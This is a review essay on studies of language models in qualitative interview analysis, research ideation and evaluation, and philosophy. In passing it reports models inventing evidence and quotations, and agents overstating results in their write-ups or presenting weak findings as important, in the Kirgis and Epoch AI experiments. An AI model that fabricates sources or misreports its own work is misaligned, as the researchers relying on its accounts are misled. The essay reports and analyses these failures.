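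Markelius and colleagues conclude that models can help with early coding and that people should take the lead on themes. Some experienced researchers would do the opposite. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) ran an hour-long workshop where 25 software engineering researchers saw an example of model-assisted analysis and wrote down the opportunities and risks. Their notes included the comment "abstraction works already very well" and a description of models as "notorious liars". Two of the five groups objected to skipping manual coding, because researchers get to know their data by coding it. One group recommended coding by hand and using the model to suggest themes.

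Nobody at the workshop scored a model's output, so these opinions do not contradict the measured drop in similarity. But a researcher who accepts good codes from a model may be worse at judging the themes later, having spent less time with the interviews, and the comparisons do not measure this. The question is a practical one. Of the 20 qualitative researchers interviewed in 2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025), 14 were already exploring the use of models to collect or analyse data.

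### Depth, autonomy and a letter from AD 659

In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh distinguish two properties of a task to help researchers decide how much of it to give a model. Interpretive depth is how far the task goes beyond what a text openly states, and autonomy is how many of the important decisions are left to the model. Researchers often increase both at once by giving a model a deep question and accepting whatever it returns. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh recommend keeping autonomy low even when the question is deep. For example, the model might extract passages, group them, and then argue against its own grouping, with a person approving each stage.

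Their first experiment shows what can go wrong without such limits. In AD 659 the caliph Ali ibn Abi Talib wrote a letter of advice to Malik al-Ashtar, his governor for Egypt. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh asked GPT-5 for evidence that the letter advocates bicameralism (a legislature with two chambers), though the letter contains none. They ran each version of the prompt 50 times.

When the prompt asked for one to ten pieces of evidence, the model produced 7.36 on average. When it asked for zero to ten, the model still produced 5.26. Adding a sentence that told the model it could say there was no evidence reduced these averages to 0.16 and 0.00. Even when the prompt asked for at least one item, 49 of the 50 runs then returned nothing, and one returned eight. All four leading models tested invented evidence in this way, to differing degrees.

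Adding one sentence therefore removed nearly all the invented evidence. But every item in the test was deliberately false, so the experiment cannot show whether the added sentence would also make a model overlook real evidence. That risk matters more in interview research, where the evidence for a theme is often subtle.

In the second experiment, GPT-5 answered a legitimate question about the same letter: which elements of constitutional government does it contain? It worked first from a single prompt, then in two stages with a coding scheme that people had approved, and then in many stages, taking each element separately before combining the results. All three versions reached the same overall conclusion, that the letter places broad legal limits on a ruler. The staged versions gave more detail and tied each claim to a quotation. Their scores for 17 elements never differed by more than two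 points out of ten. This agreement shows that the staged results were stable, but the same model produced both sets of scores, and the single-prompt version produced none.

### The open letter and its critics

Some scholars think no improvement in procedure would be enough. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter from 2025, Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and colleagues speak for 419 researchers in 32 countries. The letter concerns reflexive analysis, in which researchers examine, as part of the method, how their own background and assumptions shape their reading.

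The letter's signatories reject generative AI in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding, for three reasons. The first, which is close to the argument of Bender and colleagues, is that a model predicts words without understanding them and so cannot make meaning. The second is that qualitative research should remain a human practice. The third is that the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that companies keep how their models work secret and that the models tend to produce errors.

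Several replies accept much of this but not the ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare models with the software qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes, and argue that a model can support reflexive work under a researcher's close control. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but thinks the debate should focus on who has authority over the interpretation. The paper therefore distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people.

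Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that a model can prompt reflection without being capable of it. Goh's example is a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions, in which a model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. Human analysts had wrongly dismissed the anecdote, and the disagreement made the analysts reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh also cites 96% agreement between the model and experts in that study, but the task was to identify pupils' reasoning, which is easier to score than a new theme. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research.

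If reflexive analysis means a person examining their own standpoint, a model cannot do it, and no agreement score could show otherwise. But a researcher who consults a model can still be reflexive, as the anecdote shows. The workshop's point about familiarity is a stronger reason for caution, and it can be tested.

### Model, prompt or procedure

The best-known failure in this field came from requesting a whole analysis in one prompt. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, a study with the same lead author as the open letter, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Copilot five sets of health data that human researchers had already analysed. The prompt asked for every step of thematic analysis, with quotes, in 800 words. Each answer took about one to two minutes. On average, 58% of the quotes were fabricated, and Copilot drew most of its material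 from the first two or three pages. In the published human analyses, an average of about 15% of quotes were also missing from the data, though for one study only 15 of the 54 interviews were available to check.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, repeated the analysis of one of these datasets, which covers parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them. Copilot had invented seven of the eight quotes it supplied and altered the other. De Paoli had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes and form themes in a separate step. All 21 quotes De Paoli checked came from the transcripts, though four had words cut out. GPT-4o also produced themes about practitioners, whereas Copilot had produced none.

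The themes were still shallow. The original researchers had identified a façade and control as ways parents coped, while GPT-4o's theme was "coping mechanisms and strategies". Others were "support systems and community" and "parenting dynamics and relationships". These themes name topics, as "communication with managers" does in the nurse's case. De Paoli does not think the model did better than the original researchers. The new analysis used a different model and a different procedure, so it cannot show which change eliminated the invented quotes.

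Studies that keep the model fixed are more useful for finding the cause. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh nearly eliminated invented evidence by changing one sentence of a prompt, so wording alone can cause fabrication. Varying the number of stages improved detail but did not change the conclusion. When Parkington and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text on method, its codes hardly changed, so ignorance of the method does not explain the codes' lack of depth. The added text also made quotation worse, with 27% of passages summarizing the speaker instead of using the speaker's words. Markelius and colleagues worked phase by phase, so a one-pass procedure cannot explain the paraphrasing they describe.

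The prompt may still be causing some of the shallowness, because researchers sometimes ask for description. Ornelas and colleagues showed their workshop an example in which an engineer says of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine", and GPT-4 codes this as "recognition of false empathy". The code is a paraphrase, but they had asked for descriptive codes in the prompt and warned against abstracting too early. Neither De Paoli nor Parkington and colleagues gave the model worked examples to imitate, although such examples greatly improved GPT-3's moral predictions in the Delphi research. When Sanaei and Rajabzadeh had models classify published papers, some mistakes recurred in every run, and a few examples corrected them.

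Commercial products can also restrict how researchers analyze interviews. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data* had to merge all its transcripts into one document because Copilot accepted only one file per chat. A weak result from such a product may be poor evidence of how well the underlying model could analyze interviews one at a time.

To separate the causes of shallow analysis, researchers would need to run an older and a newer model through the same steps on the same interviews, with and without examples of interpretive coding. They would also need at least two human analysts working independently, to show how much people's analyses differ. None of these studies did all of this.

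## Research questions and ideas written by models

In the interview studies, as in most of the mathematics of 2026, people chose the question and a model worked on the answer. When a model has to come up with the question or idea itself, there is no known answer to check it against. Most tests of this come from computer science, where researchers can rate a model's proposal or carry it out and see the results.

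### Ideas before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The researchers wrote about 50 ideas for studies and reviewed ideas from people and a model without knowing which were which.

The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was part of a larger system. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

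Even experts find it hard to judge novelty from a proposal, so the study suggested that researchers carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each of 43 researchers received one random idea on a topic they knew. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours before writing a short paper. The results were scored from 1 to 10 by 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from.

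| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas also ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, the experts' ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the comparison by project is safer to rely on.

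Effectiveness ratings could easily fall, since reviewers could now see whether the method had worked. The fall in novelty ratings is more surprising, because a failed experiment does not make an idea less new. The proposals may have sounded newer than they were. Careless execution is a less likely cause, because although the researchers spent fewer hours on the model's ideas (94 against 113), reviewers rated the two sets equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

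In most cases, scores given before the experiments only weakly predicted the scores given afterward. Among the model's ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. This is a problem for any study that rates only proposals.

### Narrow questions with high novelty scores

A rating of a whole proposal mixes the interest of the question with the quality of the method. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, therefore tested the question by itself. They needed human questions for comparison, but papers often leave their question unstated. They used models to reconstruct the questions behind 746 recent computer science papers, in four steps:

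1. Pick out the cited works that inspired the paper or competed with it.
2. Extract the paper's main idea and contributions.
3. Identify the gaps in the cited works that the paper set out to fill.
4. Write the question that connects those gaps to the contributions.

This produced 1,434 reference questions. People checked a random sample of 50 and confirmed that the papers addressed all of them. A model worded the questions, but human authors had chosen to pursue them.

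Six models then read the cited works and wrote five questions for each case. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. For each measure, the result was

$$d = \max(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4, s_5) - s_{\text{ref}}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the scores of the model's five questions and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference question. The model won if $d$ was above zero. When the judges saw all six questions together, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won on non-obviousness in 79% of cases according to Gemini and 53% according to DeepSeek.

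These win rates alone do not establish that the judges preferred the model's questions. A judge who scored six questions at random, without ties, would put one of the model's five first in five cases out of six, or 83%.

The human experts' judgements are better evidence of a problem. In 50 cases, two experts compared the best of GPT-5.5's five attempts with the reference question written by human authors, without knowing which was which. One found the reference less obvious in 39 cases and the other in 28. On the same cases, Gemini favoured the reference in 4 and DeepSeek in 9. The experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time, but both preferred the human authors' questions overall.

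The experts said many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. The models had been prompted to find gaps and base their questions directly on them. Both judges gave GPT-5.5's best questions an average of 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, compared with about 2 for the reference questions. The judges may have rewarded wording about gaps more than the questions themselves.

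The experts also called many of the questions narrow, or source-bound, meaning they stayed too close to one background paper, dataset, measure or experiment. Suppose a paper presents a method that helps a model keep old knowledge while learning new facts, and tests it on one set of medical questions. A source-bound question would be whether the method still works on that set without one of its components, while a broader question would be why learning new facts makes a model lose old ones.

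When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the LLM judges directly about breadth, the judges did rate GPT-5.5's questions as narrower than the reference questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is broader, the broadest of the model's five questions averaged 1.17 and the reference 0.47. Choosing the broadest of five again favours the model, so this result is hard to dismiss. The narrowness does not come from copying the sources' wording, since a program that measures similarity of meaning placed the reference questions slightly closer to the background papers than the generated ones.

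Part of the narrowness came from the prompt. After the team removed some restrictive instructions, Gemini's questions scored as broad as the reference questions, but their originality score, with Gemini as judge, fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the reference questions in 31 and 28 of 50 cases. However, the reference questions came from some of the most cited papers in their areas, so an average researcher's questions might have lost to them as well.

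### Judges whose verdicts depend on the prompt

Developers often use LLM judges to choose among thousands of ideas or to show that a new system produces better ones. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested such judgements on 1,381 ideas from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where human reviewers had already scored the submissions for novelty. The models gave reasons much like the reviewers', but their scores often differed. A model can identify what is old and new in an idea and still misjudge how novel it is. Schopf and Färber also cite earlier studies in which models mistook well-established ideas for novel ones.

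In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) examined how much LLM judges' verdicts on novelty depend on the prompt. They took ideas that ICLR reviewers had praised as original and paired each with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in one attempt. Six LLM judges then had to choose the more novel idea in each pair.

One prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. Switching from the first prompt to the second changed GPT-5.4's answer on 56% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 53 percentage points, to below 50%.

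The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that every generated idea is less novel than the human idea paired with it. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, mostly ones that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time. The instability does not depend on this assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

Of the usual remedies, more reasoning time made only a small difference, and giving judges related papers sometimes made them worse. One judge first agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients after receiving papers that presented each concept separately. When judges compared two idea-generating systems, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of their verdicts. A developer could therefore report progress that would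 not appear under another reasonable prompt.

LLM judges do better on some other qualities. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *LigBench* (2026), GPT-5 ranked pairs of human-written papers in the same order as the papers' reviewers 82% of the time for overall rating and 83% for soundness. The older GPT-4o matched the reviewers only 55% of the time for overall rating. The test did not cover novelty, and its papers came from 2024 and 2025 conferences, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

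### Experts' votes on competing proposals

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers on study proposals written by AI systems. Each system read the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a real paper and proposed a new study. A researcher who knew the field then compared two proposals without knowing which systems had written them, and voted separately on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality.

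Fourteen models took part, along with five research agents, programs that lead a model through several stages of developing an idea. Each agent ran on two different models, which made 24 systems in all. Chen and colleagues turned the votes into ratings $s$ with the formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

and converted these to the Elo scale used in chess. The agent AI-Researcher raised the rating of the model DeepSeek V3.2 by 177 points, enough to win about 73% of contests against the same model working alone. The other four agents lowered its rating. A test of a single agent could therefore make the same model look much better or much worse at generating ideas.

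GPT-5.1 ranked first. One of its proposals addressed a known weakness of language models, which may learn that "A is B" but fail to answer that B is A. The proposal added a small trainable module for each type of relationship and gave formulas, methods to compare against and a plan for the experiments. Low-ranked systems tended to write short, generic outlines. Experts' overall preferences were especially closely related to how specific the proposals were, though a detailed plan can still fail.

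Across the 24 systems, the ratings for the five qualities all correlated above 0.95. Chen and colleagues think a general reasoning ability explains this. Alternatively, each expert may have formed one overall impression and let it guide all five votes. The correlations compare the systems' average ratings, so they do not mean that a novel proposal is usually feasible.

Length had a small effect on individual votes. When two systems of similar strength were compared, the longer proposal won about 53% of the time on novelty and 59% on specificity. The effect on the rankings was larger, since rankings adjusted for length correlated with the original ones at only 0.75 to 0.88. The adjustment may remove credit for real quality along with the bias, because a detailed proposal needs more space.

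Experts who voted on the same pair agreed 57% of the time on overall quality, so the rankings depend on thousands of votes. When Chen and colleagues asked 14 models to predict the votes, the best model matched 73% of them on overall quality, while guessing would match about 51%. Predictions were worst on feasibility. Even an excellent judge would fall well short of 100% because the experts disagreed so often.

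The arena compared AI systems only with one another, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.1's proposals are as good as a researcher's. Nobody carried out the proposals.

### From a question to a finished study

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether a model could turn a research question into a finished paper. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional credits for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the resulting papers as conference submissions.

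Both teams rejected the agent's work, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not its main weakness. The agent completed all the engineering without help, and its first ideas were close to the ones the authors had pursued.

Its judgement about the research was much weaker. It tested its hypotheses on small datasets it assembled by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as important findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviews pointed out design problems, it added caveats and kept going in the same direction.

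The authors knew an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agent's own automated reviews never recommended acceptance either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

A test with a numerical target produced a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a new training method. The experiment compared their attempts with a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper describing that method.

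GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. For example, if the human method had raised a test score from 40 to 60, the models would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both already had knowledge of the human method, so their improvement may reflect recall more than an ability to invent.

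The AI company Prime Intellect tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, on a task where agents repeatedly improve a score. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning solutions resembled ones already in the literature.

Models can still speed up research without being able to run a whole project. In a November 2026 report, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to AI's own contribution to research. However, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the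 public record of better algorithms for seven optimisation problems, such as compressing data and training small models quickly, and found no clear acceleration comparable to the one in mathematics.

### Changes across 2.5 million papers

If researchers were handing much of their thinking to models, the effects might eventually appear across the scientific literature. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They tested whether the slope of each trend changed after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

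Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent, including "underscore", and 199 became less frequent, including "good". "Delve" rose until 2024 and then fell sharply. Most other trends continued much as before, including the growing use of scientific terms and the spread of standard section headings in computer science. One exception was that computer science author teams in Asia began to grow faster.

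Bekkerman and colleagues' closest measure of ideas was topic diversity, which they calculated by comparing the vocabularies of random pairs of papers. Scores ranged from 0 for identical distributions of terms to 1 for no terms in common. Diversity stayed flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it was already falling before 2022, and the decline has since slowed slightly. Most of the apparent drop in the health and life sciences came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles.

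These results are evidence against a sudden narrowing of subjects across science. They are weak evidence about depth, because a paper that only describes a phenomenon can use the same terms as one that explains it. A paper with a source-bound question could also share its vocabulary with one that opened up a new field.

Averages can also hide changes among the people who use models most. Evans's finding that scientists who adopt AI tools study a smaller range of questions could be true even if the range across all papers has hardly changed. The data end in 2025, before the AI results in mathematics and most of the models in the research tests above.

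## Philosophical writing judged by philosophers

Researchers could test the models' computer science ideas by running the experiments, but philosophers have no such test for a theory of free will or justice. They judge it by the arguments for and against it, and they often disagree about how good those arguments are.

### Questions without an agreed method

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no known answer to check against and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions are of this kind. The paper lists whether the Riemann hypothesis is true as an example of a question that is not conceptual, and an AI-assisted proof settled it 14 months later.

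Proof checkers were essential to that result but are much less useful in philosophy. One of the arguments Cooper and colleagues collected shows why. It is meant to refute the view that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

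The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A proof checker would accept it. Philosophers would dispute whether both premises are claims about what is the case, and a proof checker cannot decide that.

Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype that uses Lean to check formalised arguments. It also records each argument's premises, the claim that they support the conclusion, and objections to that claim. People or models still have to judge whether the premises are true.

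Two days after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, Strohmaier (2026) wrote in *AI for Philosophy* that there was no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. Strohmaier, who works in both philosophy and computer science, says that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He is still optimistic, because an answer in one area of philosophy often depends on answers in several others. AI agents could formalise published theories in large numbers and search for counterexamples. He expects this to work best in fields such as decision theory, where some results can be verified.

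### Three years of blind ratings

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars from 2023 to 2025. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from a model's. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, using a rubric they had designed together.

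| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 |
| Model's average score | 2.85 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Professors' average score | 3.45 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six parts of the rubric. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 against 3.6). It scored 4.1 against 3.7 on philosophical depth.

The professors' averages come from only 11 answers a year, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance, and the preprint describes the statistical analysis as unfinished. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about $6, which gave the professors little reason to do their best work. More than half of the raters were students when the study began, and they may have valued a clear, well-organised answer more than another professor would. The professors' scores rose by almost half a point between years, although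 the same 11 people wrote the answers. Either the questions suited them better each year or the raters became more generous, so the gap within a year is more informative than the rise between years.

Even so, the participants chose questions they expected a model to struggle with and wrote the marking criteria themselves. In short answers, at least, they could not detect the lack of depth that many of them described in interviews.

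### What the philosophers said in interviews

In 2023 most participants were unfamiliar with the models and hostile to them. One professor dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". A year later, many used a model as an assistant, for example to sort through philosophers' definitions of the sublime, but did the analysis themselves.

By 2025 the participants gave the models more credit for formal skill. One student thought a model was more accurate and stable than some students at constructing syllogisms and spotting formal fallacies. But the participants also denied more firmly that a model could think philosophically. One asked whether a model could feel cut off from reality as people do when life frustrates them, since she thought philosophical problems came from that kind of experience.

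The published version of the study appeared in 2026. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes its conclusion that as participants recognised the models' formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The title comes from the researchers' description of how participants did not update their beliefs about AI as their blind ratings of it improved.

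### A better standard or a moving one

Weinberg suggests that the philosophers may have changed their standards defensively. The researchers' kinder explanation is that the study made participants think harder about what they already valued in philosophy, such as lived experience, judgements about value, and a willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects both explanations are partly true.

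The timing of the interviews counts against the accusation of moving goalposts, because each year they came before the blind ratings. When participants spoke in 2025, the last answers they had rated were GPT-4's, which had scored slightly below the professors', so they could not have been explaining away a defeat that had not happened yet. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports similar doubts from interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who found that models lacked selfhood and initiative.

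Whether the stricter standard is justified depends on what it requires, and some of its requirements concern the writing. One participant looked for answers that question the assumptions behind a question, and complained that models always work within the framework they are given. He had also challenged a model's argument about free will by trying to show that it led to absurd results, and the model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Raters could score both questioning assumptions and answering objections without knowing whether they were judging a person or a model. The study rated single answers, so a model could score well and still defend its position badly against objections.

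Other requirements concern the author. If real philosophy has to come from confusion, suffering and a commitment to life, then no text, however good, can show whether its author meets the standard. This view therefore doesn't support the claim that a model's philosophical writing is shallow, which is a claim about the text. It may still be a reasonable view of why people do philosophy, and Kaufman (2026) holds something similar, objecting that philosophy is a Socratic exercise and not a stock of truths.

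### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on this idea. Suppose Alice proposes that people should always do whatever produces the most total welfare, and Bob objects that her theory breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. If Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, both could agree that Bob's objection was nearly irrelevant without settling whether she was right.

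The dataset contains 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts scored each one on several qualities:

- **Centrality:** how important the criticised point is to the position.
- **Strength:** how successfully the critique attacks that point.
- **Correctness:** whether the critique's own claims are true.
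- **Clarity:** how unambiguous the critique is after careful reading.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the critique has nothing to do with criticising the position.

The experts also recorded whether the critique kept to a single issue and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. Short examples took about 5 to 15 minutes each to rate. When experts disagreed widely, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating, but the original stayed on record. Philosophers' checklists for moral analysis likewise divide a judgement into parts.

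Cooper and colleagues then asked models to rate the same critiques. One of their measures looks at every pair of critiques of the same position and penalises a model for putting a pair in the wrong order:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|h_i-h_j|$$

Here $h_i$ is the expert's overall score for critique $i$, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the model reverses the expert's order of $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. If an expert scores three critiques 1.0, 0.5 and 0, a model that swaps the top two gets an error of $0.5/3$, or about 0.17, while one that reverses the whole order gets 0.67. The final score averages this error over all positions.

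Models that were more capable in general also ranked the critiques better, but letting a model reason at length before answering did not usually help. In mathematics and coding, by contrast, developers can reward correct answers, and models trained to reason had made rapid progress.

### An objection that only looks right

One example of how models go wrong is a critique claiming that Aunt Dahlia's argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". The word is there, but the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept it without contradiction. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

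A better critique targets the second premise, that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. This premise implies that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. It is therefore a claim about what people ought to do, even though it doesn't contain the word "ought". The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad critique. It scored the critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness, reasoning that the first premise "smuggles in" moral content. It had noted that the premise describes a belief, but did not consider what that meant. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, of these mistakes. Part of the failure therefore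 comes from how the models were prompted, as it did with GPT-3's moral predictions.

Two features of the dataset make the models' scores hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included critiques that the best LLM judges disagreed about or wrongly rated highly, so models may make fewer mistakes on ordinary arguments. But most of the model-written critiques are weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style and ignoring the argument. The ranking of models also relies on the ratings of one person, Emery Cooper, though the experts' scores in the published examples are close. Models newer than Opus 4 may no longer be misled by the "ought" critique.

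Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes that philosophers evaluate models to produce ones that are better at philosophy than people. This would only work if the evaluations rewarded good arguments more than good presentation. Rating specific critiques is more promising than recording overall impressions of an essay, because a rater has to say what the critique gets right.

### A journal article written mostly by Claude

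In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. The journal lists him as the only author, and the acknowledgments mention Claude.

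The case shows that a model can write most of an article that a leading journal will print. It is much weaker evidence of theoretical depth, because the main idea and part of the reasoning came from Goldstein. Judging the model's contribution would require knowing which arguments were Claude's and whether the article would have held up without Goldstein's corrections. The editor in chief also described the publication as an experiment, so the journal may have had reasons to publish the article besides its quality.

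Later that month the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes associate editor Seth Lazar's explanation. He argues that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This argument would apply even if AI-written articles were excellent, so the ban is not a judgment of their quality.

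### Whether the author's identity is evidence

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* presents philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument for rejecting AI-written papers on grounds of quality, along with readers' replies. Nobody has time to assess every paper, so readers need clues about which ones deserve attention. Schwitzgebel thinks that experts write better philosophy than models do, and that experts' word choices reflect knowledge they may not be aware of having. If so, learning that an expert wrote a text is a reason to take it more seriously. He argues that approving a model's draft is no substitute for writing one, because people accept approximate words when they read but search for the right ones when they write.

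Dale Miller replies that once a journal such as *Ethics* has accepted a paper, it matters much less who wrote it. A simple calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose a share $p$ of manuscripts from some source is good, and a referee passes 80% of good manuscripts and 10% of bad ones. The probability that a manuscript is good, given that it passed, is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.8p}{0.8p+0.1(1-p)}$$

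If half of the experts' manuscripts are good, one that passes review has an 89% chance of being good. If only one in ten of the models' manuscripts is good, the chance is 47%, so authorship still matters a great deal after one review. If a second, independent referee also passes the manuscript, the chances rise to 98% for experts and 88% for models, so careful review makes authorship less important but not irrelevant.

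The argument depends on models' manuscripts usually being worse, which current submissions seem to support. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated papers have flooded some journals, and Strohmaier says that many are of dubious quality. But this may be because anyone can produce such a paper with almost no effort, and it is weak evidence of the best work a model can do. Meng and colleagues' participants preferred the model's short answers to the professors'. An article that an expert supervised as closely as Goldstein did is also more likely to be good than one generated from a single prompt.

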